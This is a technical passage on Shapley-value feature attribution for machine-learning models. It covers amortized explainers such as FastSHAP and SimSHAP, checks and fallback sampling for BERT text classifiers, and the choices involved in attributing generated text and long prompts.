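| After a step using only the "good overall" mask | −0.63 | +0.17 | +0.07 | 0.052 |
| After a step using only the "not" mask | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.122 |
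| After a step using both masks | −0.40 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.005 |

Training on either mask alone makes the scores worse, but training on both makes them much better. A positive gap raises the visible tokens' scores and, because the total is fixed, lowers the hidden tokens' scores. The two masks therefore move the score of "not" in opposite directions, and much of the change cancels. At the exact Shapley values, both gaps are 0.35 and the changes cancel completely, but a single mask would still move the explainer away from them.

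Pairing removes this noise within each step, whereas single masks would average it out only over many steps. On all four tabular datasets that Jethani and colleagues used, pairing improved accuracy for any given number of masks. They reduced the noise further by using several masks per input and many inputs per update. They also computed the loss for all classes together, which takes no extra evaluations because a classifier returns every class probability at once.

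### A surrogate for masked inputs

FastSHAP works with any value function, but by default Jethani and colleagues evaluate masked inputs with a surrogate instead of the original model. The surrogate is a second model, trained beforehand to take a masked input and predict the original model's output on the full input. An ideal surrogate returns the original model's average output over all inputs that share the visible features. Each mask takes one evaluation, and the surrogate, unlike the original model, has been trained on masked inputs.

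The surrogate also changes what the scores mean. Suppose a sentiment classifier ignores "waiter" but reacts to "rude", and the two words often appear together in reviews. When "rude" is hidden, the surrogate can still use "waiter" to help predict the classifier's output, so "waiter" receives a nonzero score. Such scores suit a user who wants to know which words carry information about the prediction. A fixed mask on the original model is better for an auditor checking whether the classifier itself responds to a word.

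### Results on tables and images

In 2021, Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with sampling on census, news and bankruptcy data. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and permutation sampling with reversed orders needed 200 to 500. On bank marketing data, FastSHAP's advantage was similar for three ways of filling in missing features.

Exact Shapley values weren't available for images, so the FastSHAP paper tested faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked regions and measuring how well a separate model could still recover the original prediction. On ImageNette, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.51 for FastSHAP, 0.52 for the gradient-based method Grad-CAM, and 0.61 for KernelSHAP using the same surrogate as FastSHAP. KernelSHAP did better than FastSHAP in the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-ranked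 regions (0.82 against 0.79, where higher is better). These results don't show how close FastSHAP's scores were to the exact Shapley values.

Training FastSHAP took 146 minutes on ImageNette, while KernelSHAP took 1,090 minutes to explain 1,000 images. FastSHAP therefore saved time after about 134 images. On CIFAR-10, where training took 694 minutes, it saved time after about 1,530 images.

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) extended the approach to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In 2024, Covert and colleagues reused that setup for their experiments with noisy labels and found that explainers trained with FastSHAP and explainers trained on noisy labels were similarly accurate at equal compute.

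### SimSHAP and the link between the two methods

The similar accuracy is less surprising in light of a common framework from Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*. They write both methods as minimising

$$\mathbb E_x\,(\phi_\theta(x)-\phi(x))^{\top}M\,(\phi_\theta(x)-\phi(x)),$$

where the matrix M determines how errors in different tokens count. Training on labels uses the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary squared error. FastSHAP's matrix comes from the KernelSHAP regression. For scores with the correct total, it acts like a multiple of the identity, which is why the constant $1/(2H_{L-1})$ appeared above.

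Zhang and colleagues built their own method, SimSHAP, from this framework. At each step, it computes a label from a few new masks, trains on that label and discards it. The label is the unbiased KernelSHAP estimate, which has high variance. FastSHAP subtracts the explainer's current predictions from the classifier's outputs before computing the error, so for an exactly additive classifier the error is zero once the scores are correct, whereas SimSHAP's labels would still vary with the masks sampled.

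This difference may explain the training times. SimSHAP reached similar accuracy to FastSHAP on three tabular datasets in less time (7.5 minutes against 11.1 on census data), but on CIFAR-10 it took 324 minutes against FastSHAP's 98. Zhang and colleagues attribute the longer time to the larger number of masks SimSHAP needed. They consider it an advantage that SimSHAP doesn't correct the total, but its network can still predict a wrong total, and correcting that would reduce the error with very little computation.

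### The comparison on text

Yang and colleagues adapted FastSHAP to their two BERT classifiers and compared its rankings with SVS-25:

| Method | Spearman, MNLI | Spearman, Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| KS-25 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| FastSHAP | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| KS-200 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Explainer trained on SVS-25 labels | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The explainer and the classifier had to share one graphics processor, which left memory for only one text per update and 32 masks per text. Yang and colleagues argue that training with so few masks is equivalent to teaching the explainer to approximate KS-32, whose scores are unreliable. The measured correlations are slightly above those of KS-25, which is roughly what we would expect if they are right.

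KS-32 estimates all the scores for a text from 32 masks. FastSHAP uses 32 masks for one small update, draws new ones each time it returns to the text, and also learns from similar texts. Random errors from individual masks can therefore average out over training, as they do with unbiased labels. The two procedures would be equivalent only if every text kept the same 32 masks throughout training and the explainer memorised each text separately.

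FastSHAP's results also contradict the argument. Jethani and colleagues used at most 64 masks per input at each training step, and their bankruptcy data has 96 features. With that many features, 64 masks are too few for KernelSHAP to have a unique solution, but the trained explainer was as accurate as KernelSHAP with more than 1,000 evaluations.

Noisy updates are a better explanation for the poor result. With m masks for each of b inputs, the variance of an update is proportional to 1/(mb) when the masks are independent. Yang and colleagues used one text per update (b = 1), so they averaged over only 32 masks. They report that training was unstable and that they had to lower the learning rate to $10^{-6}$, a fiftieth of the rate for their own explainer. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of batch size for SimSHAP on the bankruptcy data, using 32 masks per input. The average distance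 from the reference scores fell from 0.164 with 32 inputs per update to 0.098 with 1,024. These experiments used small networks on tabular data, so the size of the effect may differ for BERT.

FastSHAP also used less compute in the text comparison. It trained for 30 passes over the data, so each text contributed 960 masked inputs if the masks were new each time, while the SVS-25 label for a 150-token review took 3,751 evaluations. Training FastSHAP took three days, less than a third of the 255 hours needed to label even 5,000 reviews.

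The memory limit may be avoidable. A developer can process texts one at a time, add up their gradients and update the weights after every 64 texts, which gives the same averaging as a batch of 64 but uses less memory. Training uses the classifier's outputs but not its gradients, so the software can also discard the classifier's intermediate results. Yang and colleagues describe an extensive search over training settings but don't mention either measure. A fair test would use them, give both methods the same number of evaluations, and keep padding as the mask, because a surrogate would produce different Shapley values from those that SVS-25 estimates.

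### When to use each method

The image results give no reason to expect a large difference in accuracy at equal compute, so practical constraints should decide:

- **Memory.** FastSHAP needs the explained model's outputs throughout training. With precomputed labels, a developer can run the explained model first, on different hardware if necessary, and then remove it from memory. The larger the explained model, the more this matters.
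- **Reuse.** Stored labels allow any number of training runs. FastSHAP discards its evaluations after each step, so every new learning rate or network design requires them again. Storing the masks and outputs would avoid this, but training repeatedly on a small fixed set of masks brings back the problem that Yang and colleagues describe.
- **Black-box access.** Neither method needs the explained model's weights. For a model behind a paid interface, 960 masked inputs per text would be expensive, and so would SVS-25 labels. A surrogate needs only one call per training text, because all the masked inputs go to the surrogate. It can supply the outputs for either method, if the change in the scores' meaning is acceptable.
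- **Supply of texts.** FastSHAP suits a small classifier with a constant stream of new texts, because training can continue on new texts and masks for as long as the scores keep improving.

For most text classifiers, precomputed labels are the safer choice. Developers who use FastSHAP still need reference scores for a few hundred held-out texts, because the minimum possible loss is unknown and they can't judge the explainer's accuracy from the loss alone.

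## Checking an amortized explainer and correcting its errors

An amortized explainer returns the same scores every time it processes a text, so running it again does not reveal errors. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a lukewarm pizza review that a Yelp classifier labelled negative. The paper's computationally intensive reference method identified "not amazing" as a reason for the label, but the amortized explainer missed the phrase. Finding such errors requires reference scores for some of the texts, and correcting them usually requires further evaluations of the explained model.

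### Retraining the explainer

Agreement between retrained explainers falls from 0.77 to 0.45 on MNLI and from 0.76 to 0.40 on Yelp when they learn from only 10% of the training data. Yang and colleagues trained each explainer on a different random sample. Two random 10% samples share about 10% of their texts, while two 70% samples share about 70%, so some of the rise in agreement with larger samples may come from the shared texts.

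With all the data, the MNLI explainers agree with each other slightly more than the Yelp explainers do, but match the SVS-25 reference much less closely.

### Noise in the reference scores

Sampling error in the reference scores lowers an explainer's measured correlation with them. Two independent runs of SVS-25 agree at only 0.75 on MNLI and 0.84 on Yelp. A standard correction for this noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reference's agreement with itself:

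$$r_{\text{exact}}\approx\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{reference}}}}$$

This correction raises the MNLI result from 0.42 to about 0.48 and the Yelp result from 0.61 to about 0.67. The corrected figures estimate the explainers' correlation with the exact Shapley values. Yang and colleagues don't make this correction.

The same formula gives the noise ceiling, the highest correlation to expect between any explainer, even a perfect one, and one SVS-25 run. It is √0.75 = 0.87 on MNLI and √0.84 = 0.92 on Yelp. A perfect explainer could exceed SVS-25's agreement with itself, which Yang and colleagues list as an upper bound, because only one of the two rankings being compared would contain noise.

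The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The two reference runs are equally noisy, and their errors are independent of each other and of the exact scores.
- The explainer's errors are unrelated to the reference's errors. This requires test texts whose labels the explainer has not seen.
- The formula, which holds for ordinary linear correlation, is also a good approximation for rankings.

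An error shared by both reference runs, such as one from a reused random seed, would count as agreement and make the reference look more accurate than it is. Comparing a sampling method with exact values avoids this problem. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) does this for support vector classifiers, an older type of text classifier whose structure allows a nearly exact calculation. Across four text collections, the median error of KernelSHAP was 10% to 43% of the typical largest score in a text. The median error of a sampling method based on random orders was 16% to 84%, though that method ran for much less time. SVS-25 on BERT may be more or less accurate, but these results show how inaccurate a sampled reference can be.

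#### Errors that retrained explainers share

The corrected figures also show that retraining reveals only part of the error, because retrained explainers make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of two retrained explainers were unrelated, the explainers would agree with each other at roughly the square of their correlation with the exact scores. That square is below 0.25 on MNLI and below 0.45 on Yelp, but the actual agreement is 0.77 and 0.76.

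Averaging several explainers therefore helps only a little. Under the same assumptions, averaging five would raise the correlation with SVS-25 from 0.42 to about 0.46 on MNLI and from 0.61 to about 0.68 on Yelp. Averaging an unlimited number would raise it to only about 0.48 on MNLI and 0.70 on Yelp. Reducing the errors that the explainers share requires training them better or evaluating the classifier on the text itself.

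### Texts from another domain

Yang and colleagues also applied their Yelp classifier and its explainer to SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. This tested the explainer on new texts but not on a new model. The explainer's correlation with SVS-25 was about 0.50, compared with 0.61 on Yelp. KS-100 reached 0.46 and took 1.6 seconds per text, compared with 0.017 seconds for the explainer. KS-200 did slightly better than KS-100 but took longer.

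KernelSHAP is a weak baseline on SST-2 too. For a 25-token sentence, KS-100 uses 102 evaluations, enough for permutation sampling with four random orders. Three orders were about as accurate as the explainer on Yelp, so four might well match or beat it on SST-2. Yang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Their paper suggests that developers may not need a new explainer for each domain, but warns against explaining predictions on out-of-domain texts without verification. The warning deserves more weight, because restaurant and film reviews share much of their emotional vocabulary, and moving from restaurant reviews to legal complaints would be a harder test.

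Another experiment applied an MNLI classifier to MRPC, which tests whether two sentences have the same meaning. A second model used the attribution scores to adjust the classifier's answers. Accuracy was 68.0% with the amortized scores, 67.4% with KS-2000 and 67.3% with the same constant score for every token. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the explainer generalises. But the amortized scores added only 0.7 percentage points over constant ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about the scores' accuracy on MRPC.

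### Predicting which explanations are wrong

An explainer's accuracy varies from text to text, even among familiar texts. Selective Explanations, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, tries to identify the texts where the explainer's errors are largest and runs the classifier again only for those.

1. Train an amortized explainer.
2. Compute an uncertainty score that predicts how large the explainer's error is on each text.
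3. Choose the coverage α, the share of texts that will keep their amortized scores. On a separate set of calibration texts, find the threshold that a share α of the uncertainty scores do not exceed.
4. For a new text at or below the threshold, return the amortized scores.
5. For a text above it, compute a sampled estimate and return a weighted average of that estimate and the amortized scores.

The method offers two ways to compute the uncertainty. Ensemble uncertainty (the paper calls it deep uncertainty) trains 20 explainers with different seeds, computes the variance of their predictions for each token, and averages it over the text. Learned uncertainty needs only one explainer and a small separate network. This network takes the average of the text's token vectors and is trained to predict the squared difference between the explainer's scores and SVS-12 scores.

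Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested both on two text datasets, Yelp and Toxigen (a collection for detecting toxic language), and two tabular ones. The table shows how well each uncertainty score ranked the inputs by their actual squared error, and how much lower the error was for the half of the inputs judged safest:

| Dataset | Spearman with error, ensemble | Spearman with error, learned | Error, all inputs | Error, safest half |
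|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| Census income | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News popularity | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.032 | 0.025 |

The other half of the texts must have had an average error of about 0.15 on Yelp and 0.057 on Toxigen. The safest half's error was about half as large on Yelp and an eighth as large on Toxigen.

Learned uncertainty worked better on both text datasets, probably because an ensemble detects only errors that differ between explainers. If all 20 explainers miss "not amazing", their variance is low and the text is not flagged. The additional network can learn that the explainer tends to fail on such reviews.

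But learned uncertainty also reflects noise in the SVS-12 scores, because that noise adds to the squared difference that the network predicts. The network can therefore flag a text that the explainer scores well, just because sampling is noisy there. The network should also learn from texts that the explainer wasn't trained on, since a large explainer may have memorised its training labels, which would make its errors on the training texts misleadingly small.

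#### What the results cover

The explainer in these experiments was much weaker than the one Yang and colleagues trained. On Yelp, Monteiro Paes and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of about 0.2 with their reference, KernelSHAP with roughly 8,000 masks (KS-8000). Two KS-8000 runs agree at 0.63 on Yelp, so correcting for noise in the reference raises the 0.2 only to about 0.25. They trained only a linear layer on the language model's token vectors, using 2,000 texts with SVS-12 labels. The errors of a stronger explainer may be harder to predict.

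These results concern squared error, not ranking accuracy. On Yelp, the texts with the lowest squared error also tended to have the most accurate rankings, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't report the same for Toxigen. Texts with small scores usually have small squared errors, so a measure could appear successful just by picking out such texts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest training the network to predict Spearman correlation instead for users who need rankings.

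### Blending with a sampled estimate

For a text above the threshold, the obvious remedy is to discard the amortized scores and use the sampled ones. Blending the two can be more accurate. Let A(x) be the amortized scores for text x, and M(x) the sampled estimate. The method returns

$$\lambda A(x)+(1-\lambda)M(x).$$

To choose the weight λ, it groups the calibration texts by uncertainty and computes a second sampled estimate M′(x) for each text. Within a group, the weight that brings the blend closest to M′ is

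$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_x\langle M(x)-M'(x),\;M(x)-A(x)\rangle}{\sum_x\|M(x)-A(x)\|^2}.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two differences token by token and adding up the products. The formula comes from setting the derivative of the squared error to zero. New texts don't need M′, because the software stores one λ for each group.

If M and M′ are independent and unbiased, and the explainer's errors are unrelated to theirs, λ is approximately

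$$\frac{N}{N+E},$$

where N is the variance of the sampled estimate and E is the explainer's squared error. The noisier the sampling, the more weight the explainer receives. The blend's expected squared error is NE/(N + E), which is lower than either N or E.

For "not good", the exact scores are −0.45 and +0.05, and an estimate from one random order has an average squared error of 0.245. If the explainer predicts −0.10 and +0.05, its squared error is 0.1225. The best weighted average of the two estimates gives the explainer a weight of two thirds and has an average squared error of about 0.082.

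M and M′ must come from different random seeds. If both use the same seed, M − M′ and λ are zero, and the blend gives the explainer no weight.

#### Results for the worst explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used SVS-12 for the blend on both text datasets. On Yelp, blending the explanations of the 20% of texts with the highest uncertainty reduced the squared error of the worst-explained 5% by about 30%. Spearman correlation, which measures ranking accuracy, was higher for the worst 4% of explanations after blending than for the worst 10% before. The average correlation across all texts rose from about 0.2 to just over 0.3. Since blending changed only a fifth of the explanations, the correlations for that fifth must have risen by about 0.5 on average.

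On Toxigen, SVS-12 had a higher squared error than the explainer. Replacing the flagged explanations with sampled ones increased the average error, while blending the two reduced it. Blending had a smaller advantage for rankings. Sampling alone gave rankings at least about as good as the explainer's on every dataset, and blending gave rankings that were similar to or better than those from sampling alone.

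Sampling takes most of the computation. For a 150-token review, SVS-12 takes 1,801 evaluations, so using it on 20% of reviews takes about 360 per review on average. That is enough to run permutation sampling with two orders on every review. If a user can run at most B evaluations per text on average, including the explainer's pass, and the sampled estimate takes n, the lowest possible coverage (the share of texts that keep the explainer's estimate) is (n + 1 − B)/n.

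#### Removing the explainer's bias

A blend keeps a share λ of any systematic error in the amortized scores. The regression-adjusted estimator of Witter and colleagues is an unbiased alternative. It needs a simpler model with known Shapley values, which can be built from the explainer's scores. This model starts with the classifier's output on the fully masked text and adds the amortized score of each visible token. Its exact Shapley values are the amortized scores, so sampling only has to estimate the differences between those scores and the classifier's true Shapley values. Cross-fitting isn't necessary because the explainer was trained on other texts.

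This correction does not improve permutation sampling, however. In an additive model, a token has the same marginal effect in every order, so the correction adds the token's amortized score and subtracts the same amount from the sampled effects, leaving the original estimate unchanged. It can help only with estimators that remain noisy even when the classifier is additive, such as maximum sample reuse.

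### Local adaption

Yang and colleagues proposed a simpler way to combine the explainer with sampling, which they call local adaption. It starts with the amortized scores, adds the marginal effects from m random orders, and divides by m. They expected this to help with tokens that the explainer handles badly, such as rare words. The table gives the Spearman correlations with SVS-25:

| Orders (m) | MNLI, sampling only | MNLI, local adaption | Yelp, sampling only | Yelp, local adaption |
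|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (explainer only) | – | 0.42 | – | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The explainer reduces the number of token orders that must be sampled by up to two. On MNLI, local adaption with two orders matches sampling with three, and on Yelp, local adaption with three matches sampling with five. With five orders, local adaption improves on sampling by only 0.02 on both datasets.

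#### An error in the printed algorithm

The algorithm adds up m + 1 sets of scores, one from the explainer and m from the random orders, but divides by m. Dividing by m would be correct if the sum started from zero instead of the amortized scores, because only m sets would remain. Yang's dissertation contains the same division.

Dividing by m instead of m + 1 multiplies every score in a text by the same positive number, so the rankings don't change, and neither do the correlations in the table.

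The totals do change. The marginal effects in each order add up to the required total T. If the amortized scores add up to $T_A$, the algorithm returns scores with a total of

$$\frac{mT+T_A}{m}=T+\frac{T_A}{m}.$$

Even if the explainer's total is correct, the result is 50% too large with two orders, 33% too large with three and 20% too large with five. For "not good", suppose the explainer returns the exact scores and sampling draws each of the two orders once. The three sets of scores add up to −1.35 for "not" and +0.15 for "good". Dividing by two gives −0.675 and +0.075, a total of −0.60 instead of −0.40. Dividing by three gives the exact scores, −0.45 and +0.05.

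#### A better weight for the explainer

Dividing by m + 1 fixes the totals but gives the explainer the same weight as a single random order. On Yelp, the explainer's rankings are about as accurate as those from three orders. If its squared error is also about the same as theirs, its best weight is 3/(3 + m). With two orders, this weight is 60%, compared with 33% in local adaption. The reweighted blend should then be about as accurate as five orders, which reached 0.69, while local adaption reached 0.64.

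This estimate assumes that the explainer's errors are unrelated to the sampling errors. It also assumes that equal rank correlation indicates equal squared error, which may not be true. Fitting λ on calibration texts avoids the second assumption and requires no extra evaluations for new texts.

### An acceptance procedure

Before using an explainer, a developer can combine these checks as follows:

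1. **Collect a held-out reference sample.** Take about 400 recent texts that played no part in training, and compute two independent SVS-25 runs, R and R′, for each. At the speed measured on Yelp, this takes about 41 hours, or 16% of the time needed to label 5,000 training reviews. Use half the texts to set the threshold and weights, and keep the other half for the final test.

2. **Measure accuracy.** Calculate the explainer's correlation with the reference, the agreement between R and R′, and the corrected correlation. Also compare the top five tokens. On the same texts, test permutation sampling with as many orders as users could afford, using new seeds. If sampling does better and is fast enough, there is no reason to use the explainer.

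3. **Break down the results by length and rare tokens.** Calculate the noise ceiling separately for each length group, because the reference may be noisier for some lengths than for others. Then compare tokens that were rare in the training texts with common ones, using the relative error
$$\frac{\sum(A-R)(A-R')}{\sum R\,R'}.$$
Over many tokens, the random errors in R and R′ cancel in both sums, because the two runs are independent. A perfect explainer scores about 0, while one that returns zero for every token scores exactly 1. If rare tokens score close to 1, the explainer has learned almost nothing useful about them. Negated phrases and predictions near the classifier's decision boundary deserve the same check.

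4. **Check the sum.** Compare the total of the raw amortized scores with the difference between the classifier's outputs on the full and the fully masked text. This takes at most two evaluations. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), an amortized explainer for networks that solve differential equations, likewise uses two passes of the explained model to enforce the correct total. The check must come before any such correction, because corrected scores always pass. It can reveal that the explainer has scored the wrong class, since the total then has the wrong sign. It can't show whether the credit went to the right tokens, because giving every token an equal share also produces the correct total.

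5. **Set a rule for falling back on sampling.** Send a text to permutation sampling if its uncertainty exceeds the threshold, if its raw total is further off than for 95% of the calibration texts, or if it is longer than any text in the reference sample. Blend the sampled scores with the amortized ones using the fitted λ, but use sampling alone for texts from a new domain, because λ may be wrong there. Then test the complete system, including the fallback, on the unused half of the reference sample. Report the worst-explained texts as well as the average. With only 200 test texts, the worst 5% are just ten, so it is practical to read them individually.

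6. **Monitor the share of texts that trigger the fallback.** If the rule sent 20% of calibration texts to sampling but now sends 40%, the incoming texts have probably changed. The developer should then collect a new reference sample before relying on the amortized scores again. A stable share isn't proof of continued accuracy, so a small random selection of accepted texts should still receive new reference scores at regular intervals.

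## Attributing generated text and long prompts

A classifier returns one set of class probabilities for each text, but a model that writes text produces new probabilities at every step, and each token it writes becomes part of its next input. To compute Shapley values for such a model, one must first choose which number to explain and which text to attribute it to. Long prompts also require more computation. With 25 orders, a 5,000-token prompt takes 125,001 evaluations, each a pass through a model that may have billions of parameters.

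### Which number to explain

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists five choices that determine what an attribution for generated text means: the score, what stays fixed, the output to explain, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit.

The simplest score is the logit of one generated token, the raw number that the model converts into a probability by comparing it with the logits of all other possible tokens. A prompt word that raises every logit equally receives credit under this score, even though it changes no probability. Using the token's log-probability as the score avoids this problem. To explain why a model answered "True" instead of "False", an analyst can use the difference between the two log-probabilities.

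Nguyen measured how much this choice matters on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open decoder, using 120 factual questions. Nguyen computed the attributions with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. The Spearman correlation between the rankings of prompt tokens was 0.57 for the logit and log-probability, 0.62 for the logit and probability, and only 0.47 for the log-probability and probability, even though a token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together.

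The same thing can happen with exact Shapley values. Suppose a prompt has three sentences, A, B and C. The probability of the response is 0.10 when only A is visible and 0.01 when only B is. When C is also visible, it is 0.50 with A and 0.80 with B. A's Shapley value minus B's is the average of the A-minus-B differences without C and with C. For the probability, that is (0.09 − 0.30)/2 = −0.105, so B scores higher. For the natural logarithm of the probability, it is (2.30 − 0.47)/2 = +0.92, so A scores higher. The ranking changes because the gap between 0.01 and 0.10 is smaller than the gap between 0.50 and 0.80 in probability but larger in log probability.

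#### Scoring a whole response

The log-probability of a response y with T tokens, given the prompt x, is a sum:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

To evaluate a masked prompt, the software appends the original response and computes the probability of each response token in one forward pass, however long the response is. Because Shapley values are additive, the scores for the whole response are the sums of the scores for its tokens. A developer can therefore sample the masks once and then explain any word or sentence of the response without further evaluations.

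Probabilities are less practical for long responses. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, and hiding part of the prompt usually lowers it further. Log-probabilities avoid this problem, but a single token can dominate them. If hiding a sentence lowers the probability of one name from 0.9 to one in a million, the log-probability falls by as much as if 130 other tokens had each dropped from 0.9 to 0.81. Explaining each sentence of the response separately keeps one such name from dominating the scores for the other sentences.

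Some methods instead have the model generate a new response to every masked prompt and measure how similar it is to the original response. This works even when a commercial interface returns only text. But it takes one generation step per new token, and the result depends on the similarity measure. An embedding model, which turns each response into a vector, may produce similar vectors for "the patient has influenza" and "the patient doesn't have influenza".

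### Which text can receive credit

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and an analyst wants to explain "noir". Nguyen distinguishes three versions of the question:

| Question | Score | Text that can receive credit | Text that stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped predict the next token? | Log-probability of "noir" | Prompt and "Le chien est" | None |
| Which prompt words explain this token, given the words before it? | Log-probability of "noir" | Prompt | "Le chien est" |
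| Which prompt words explain the whole translation? | Log-probability of the full sentence | Prompt | The full French sentence |

Fixed text remains in every masked input but isn't a player. In the example, most of the credit for the next token goes to "Le chien est" if those words are players, and to "black" if they are fixed.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for mistaking an answer to the next-token question for an explanation in terms of the prompt. For example, a developer investigating an invented fact in a summary may find that most of the credit went to the summary's own earlier words. This doesn't mean the source document had no influence, because those earlier words may themselves depend on it.

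In the OLMoE experiment, earlier output received 29% of the total attribution on average, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, which mark where each conversation turn starts and ends. Fixing the earlier output removed its share and also reordered the prompt tokens, whose new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so these shares may be quite different for long responses. For Shapley values, it makes sense to leave the formatting tokens visible in every mask, since a prompt without them is unlike anything the model normally receives.

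Holding the earlier output fixed leaves out part of the prompt's influence. Suppose "dog" leads the model to write "chien", and "chien" makes "noir" more likely than the feminine "noire". Under the second question, "dog" gets no credit for this indirect effect on "noir". The score in the third question covers every word of the translation, so it includes the effect of "dog" on "chien".

An analyst may also want to score the model's earlier output. Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, and the analyst can treat each sentence in them as a player to find out which sentences the answer depends on.

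The size of the units matters too, because token scores don't always add up to sentence scores. Suppose two words in one sentence and one word in another raise the output by w, but only when all three are visible. With tokens as players, each word scores w/3, so the first sentence's words total 2w/3, whereas with sentences as players, each sentence scores w/2. An analyst who needs sentence scores should therefore mask whole sentences.

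A faithfulness test has to use the same setup as the attribution method. It should mask only the text that can receive credit, keep the fixed text in place and rescore the original response. A test that generates a new response measures something the scores were not designed to predict.

Nguyen found that an attribution method can hold even a model's internal decisions fixed. OLMoE sends each token through a few of many "expert" subnetworks. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the change in the model's output, but with 200 steps along the path, the median gap was 47% of that change. The gap fell to 17% when the choice of experts stayed fixed. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP don't have this problem.

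Diffusion language models start from fully masked or noisy text and refine all of it over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. An analyst can therefore also ask which step determined the answer. The players are then steps instead of tokens, and testing a step means perturbing it and rerunning the steps after it.

### Randomly generated responses

If a model picks its words at random, two responses to the same masked prompt can differ. The value function then has no single value for a given set of tokens, and the conditions that define the Shapley value are no longer guaranteed to hold. Naudot and colleagues examined which conditions still hold when the value function is the similarity between the embedding of a new response and that of the response to the full prompt.

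| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy condition | Model calls for n features | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New response at every use | No | If observed | If observed | n × 2ⁿ | 10,240 |
| One stored response per subset | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2ⁿ | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of w features | No | No | Yes | (n − w + 1) × 2ʷ | 64 for w = 3 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | n + 1 | 11 |

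The efficiency property holds because the value of each partly masked prompt enters the sum of the scores with positive and negative signs that cancel. If the software generates a new response each time it evaluates the same masked prompt, the values differ and leave a random remainder in the total.

"If observed" means the condition holds only for the responses the model happened to produce. A symptom that doesn't affect the distribution of a model's diagnoses should score zero. But the responses with and without it will usually differ by chance, so the condition doesn't apply and the symptom gets a random score.

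Storing responses doesn't solve this second problem. It turns one set of random responses into a fixed value function, and the scores satisfy all the conditions for that function. A second run that starts with an empty store produces a different function and different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored responses can make a model look less random than it is in use.

Even so, storing payoffs is better than redrawing them. In an exact calculation, each token's score uses every subset once, so storing doesn't change the noise in that score. With ten tokens and independent noise of standard deviation σ in every payoff, each score has a standard deviation of about 0.22σ either way. Storing takes a tenth of the calls and makes the scores add up to the correct total. Leave-one-out scores are much noisier, at 1.41σ, because each is the difference between just two payoffs.

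Averaging several responses for each subset reduces the noise and moves the scores towards those for the model's expected payoff. According to Naudot and colleagues, averaging doesn't restore efficiency when the software draws new responses at every use. Storing the averages restores it. With the 10,240 calls of the first method, a user could draw ten responses for each of the 1,024 subsets and store their average. This would divide the noise by about three and keep the total correct.

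Permutation sampling can also keep the correct total without storing every subset. Each evaluation within an order ends one step and starts the next, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum even if they are random. The user only has to store the payoffs for the full and fully masked prompts.

The sliding window method calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time, keeps all the others visible, and averages the results over windows. Naudot and colleagues show with a four-feature example that this violates efficiency and symmetry. Their printed scores are 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, but these leave out the features outside each window. Their algorithm keeps those features visible, which gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2. These scores still violate both properties, because they add up to 3.25 instead of 2 and differ for two interchangeable features. The method also misses interactions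 between distant words, which are common in long prompts.

They tested the methods with GPT-4.1 mini on lists of four to ten symptoms. Across prompt sizes, the scores from stored responses stayed closest to the redrawn scores, and leave-one-out scores fluctuated most. The redrawn scores were the reference, although they also contain decoding noise.

When the interface provides probabilities, scoring a fixed response avoids all of this because it involves no random sampling. Scoring explains why the model could produce that particular response, whereas regeneration shows how its responses change when part of the prompt is missing.

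### What an additive score loses

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPEX* for scoring combinations of words as well as individual ones. Their example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which contains a double negative. Separate scores for "never" and "fails" can't show that the two words are positive only together.

They measure faithfulness by hiding random parts of the input and checking how well an explanation predicts the model's output. They score these predictions with R², the share of the variation in the output that the predictions account for. A perfect explanation scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

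Interactions limit how high any additive explanation can score. Suppose k words change the output only when all of them are visible, and each word is visible in half of the masks. The best possible additive scores then reach

$$R^2=\frac{k}{2^k-1},$$

which is 0.67 for two words, 0.43 for three and 0.27 for four. More evaluations can't raise this limit. It is the same for redundant information, such as k passages that each contain the answer, where any one of them is enough.

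Exact Shapley values can do much worse on this test. In the three-word case, each word scores w/3, so the explanation predicts 2w/3 when two words are visible, although the real effect is zero. This gives an R² of −0.90. The best additive scores for random half-masked inputs are the Banzhaf values, here w/4 each, plus a suitable constant. The Banzhaf values add up to 3w/4, not w, so they violate efficiency.

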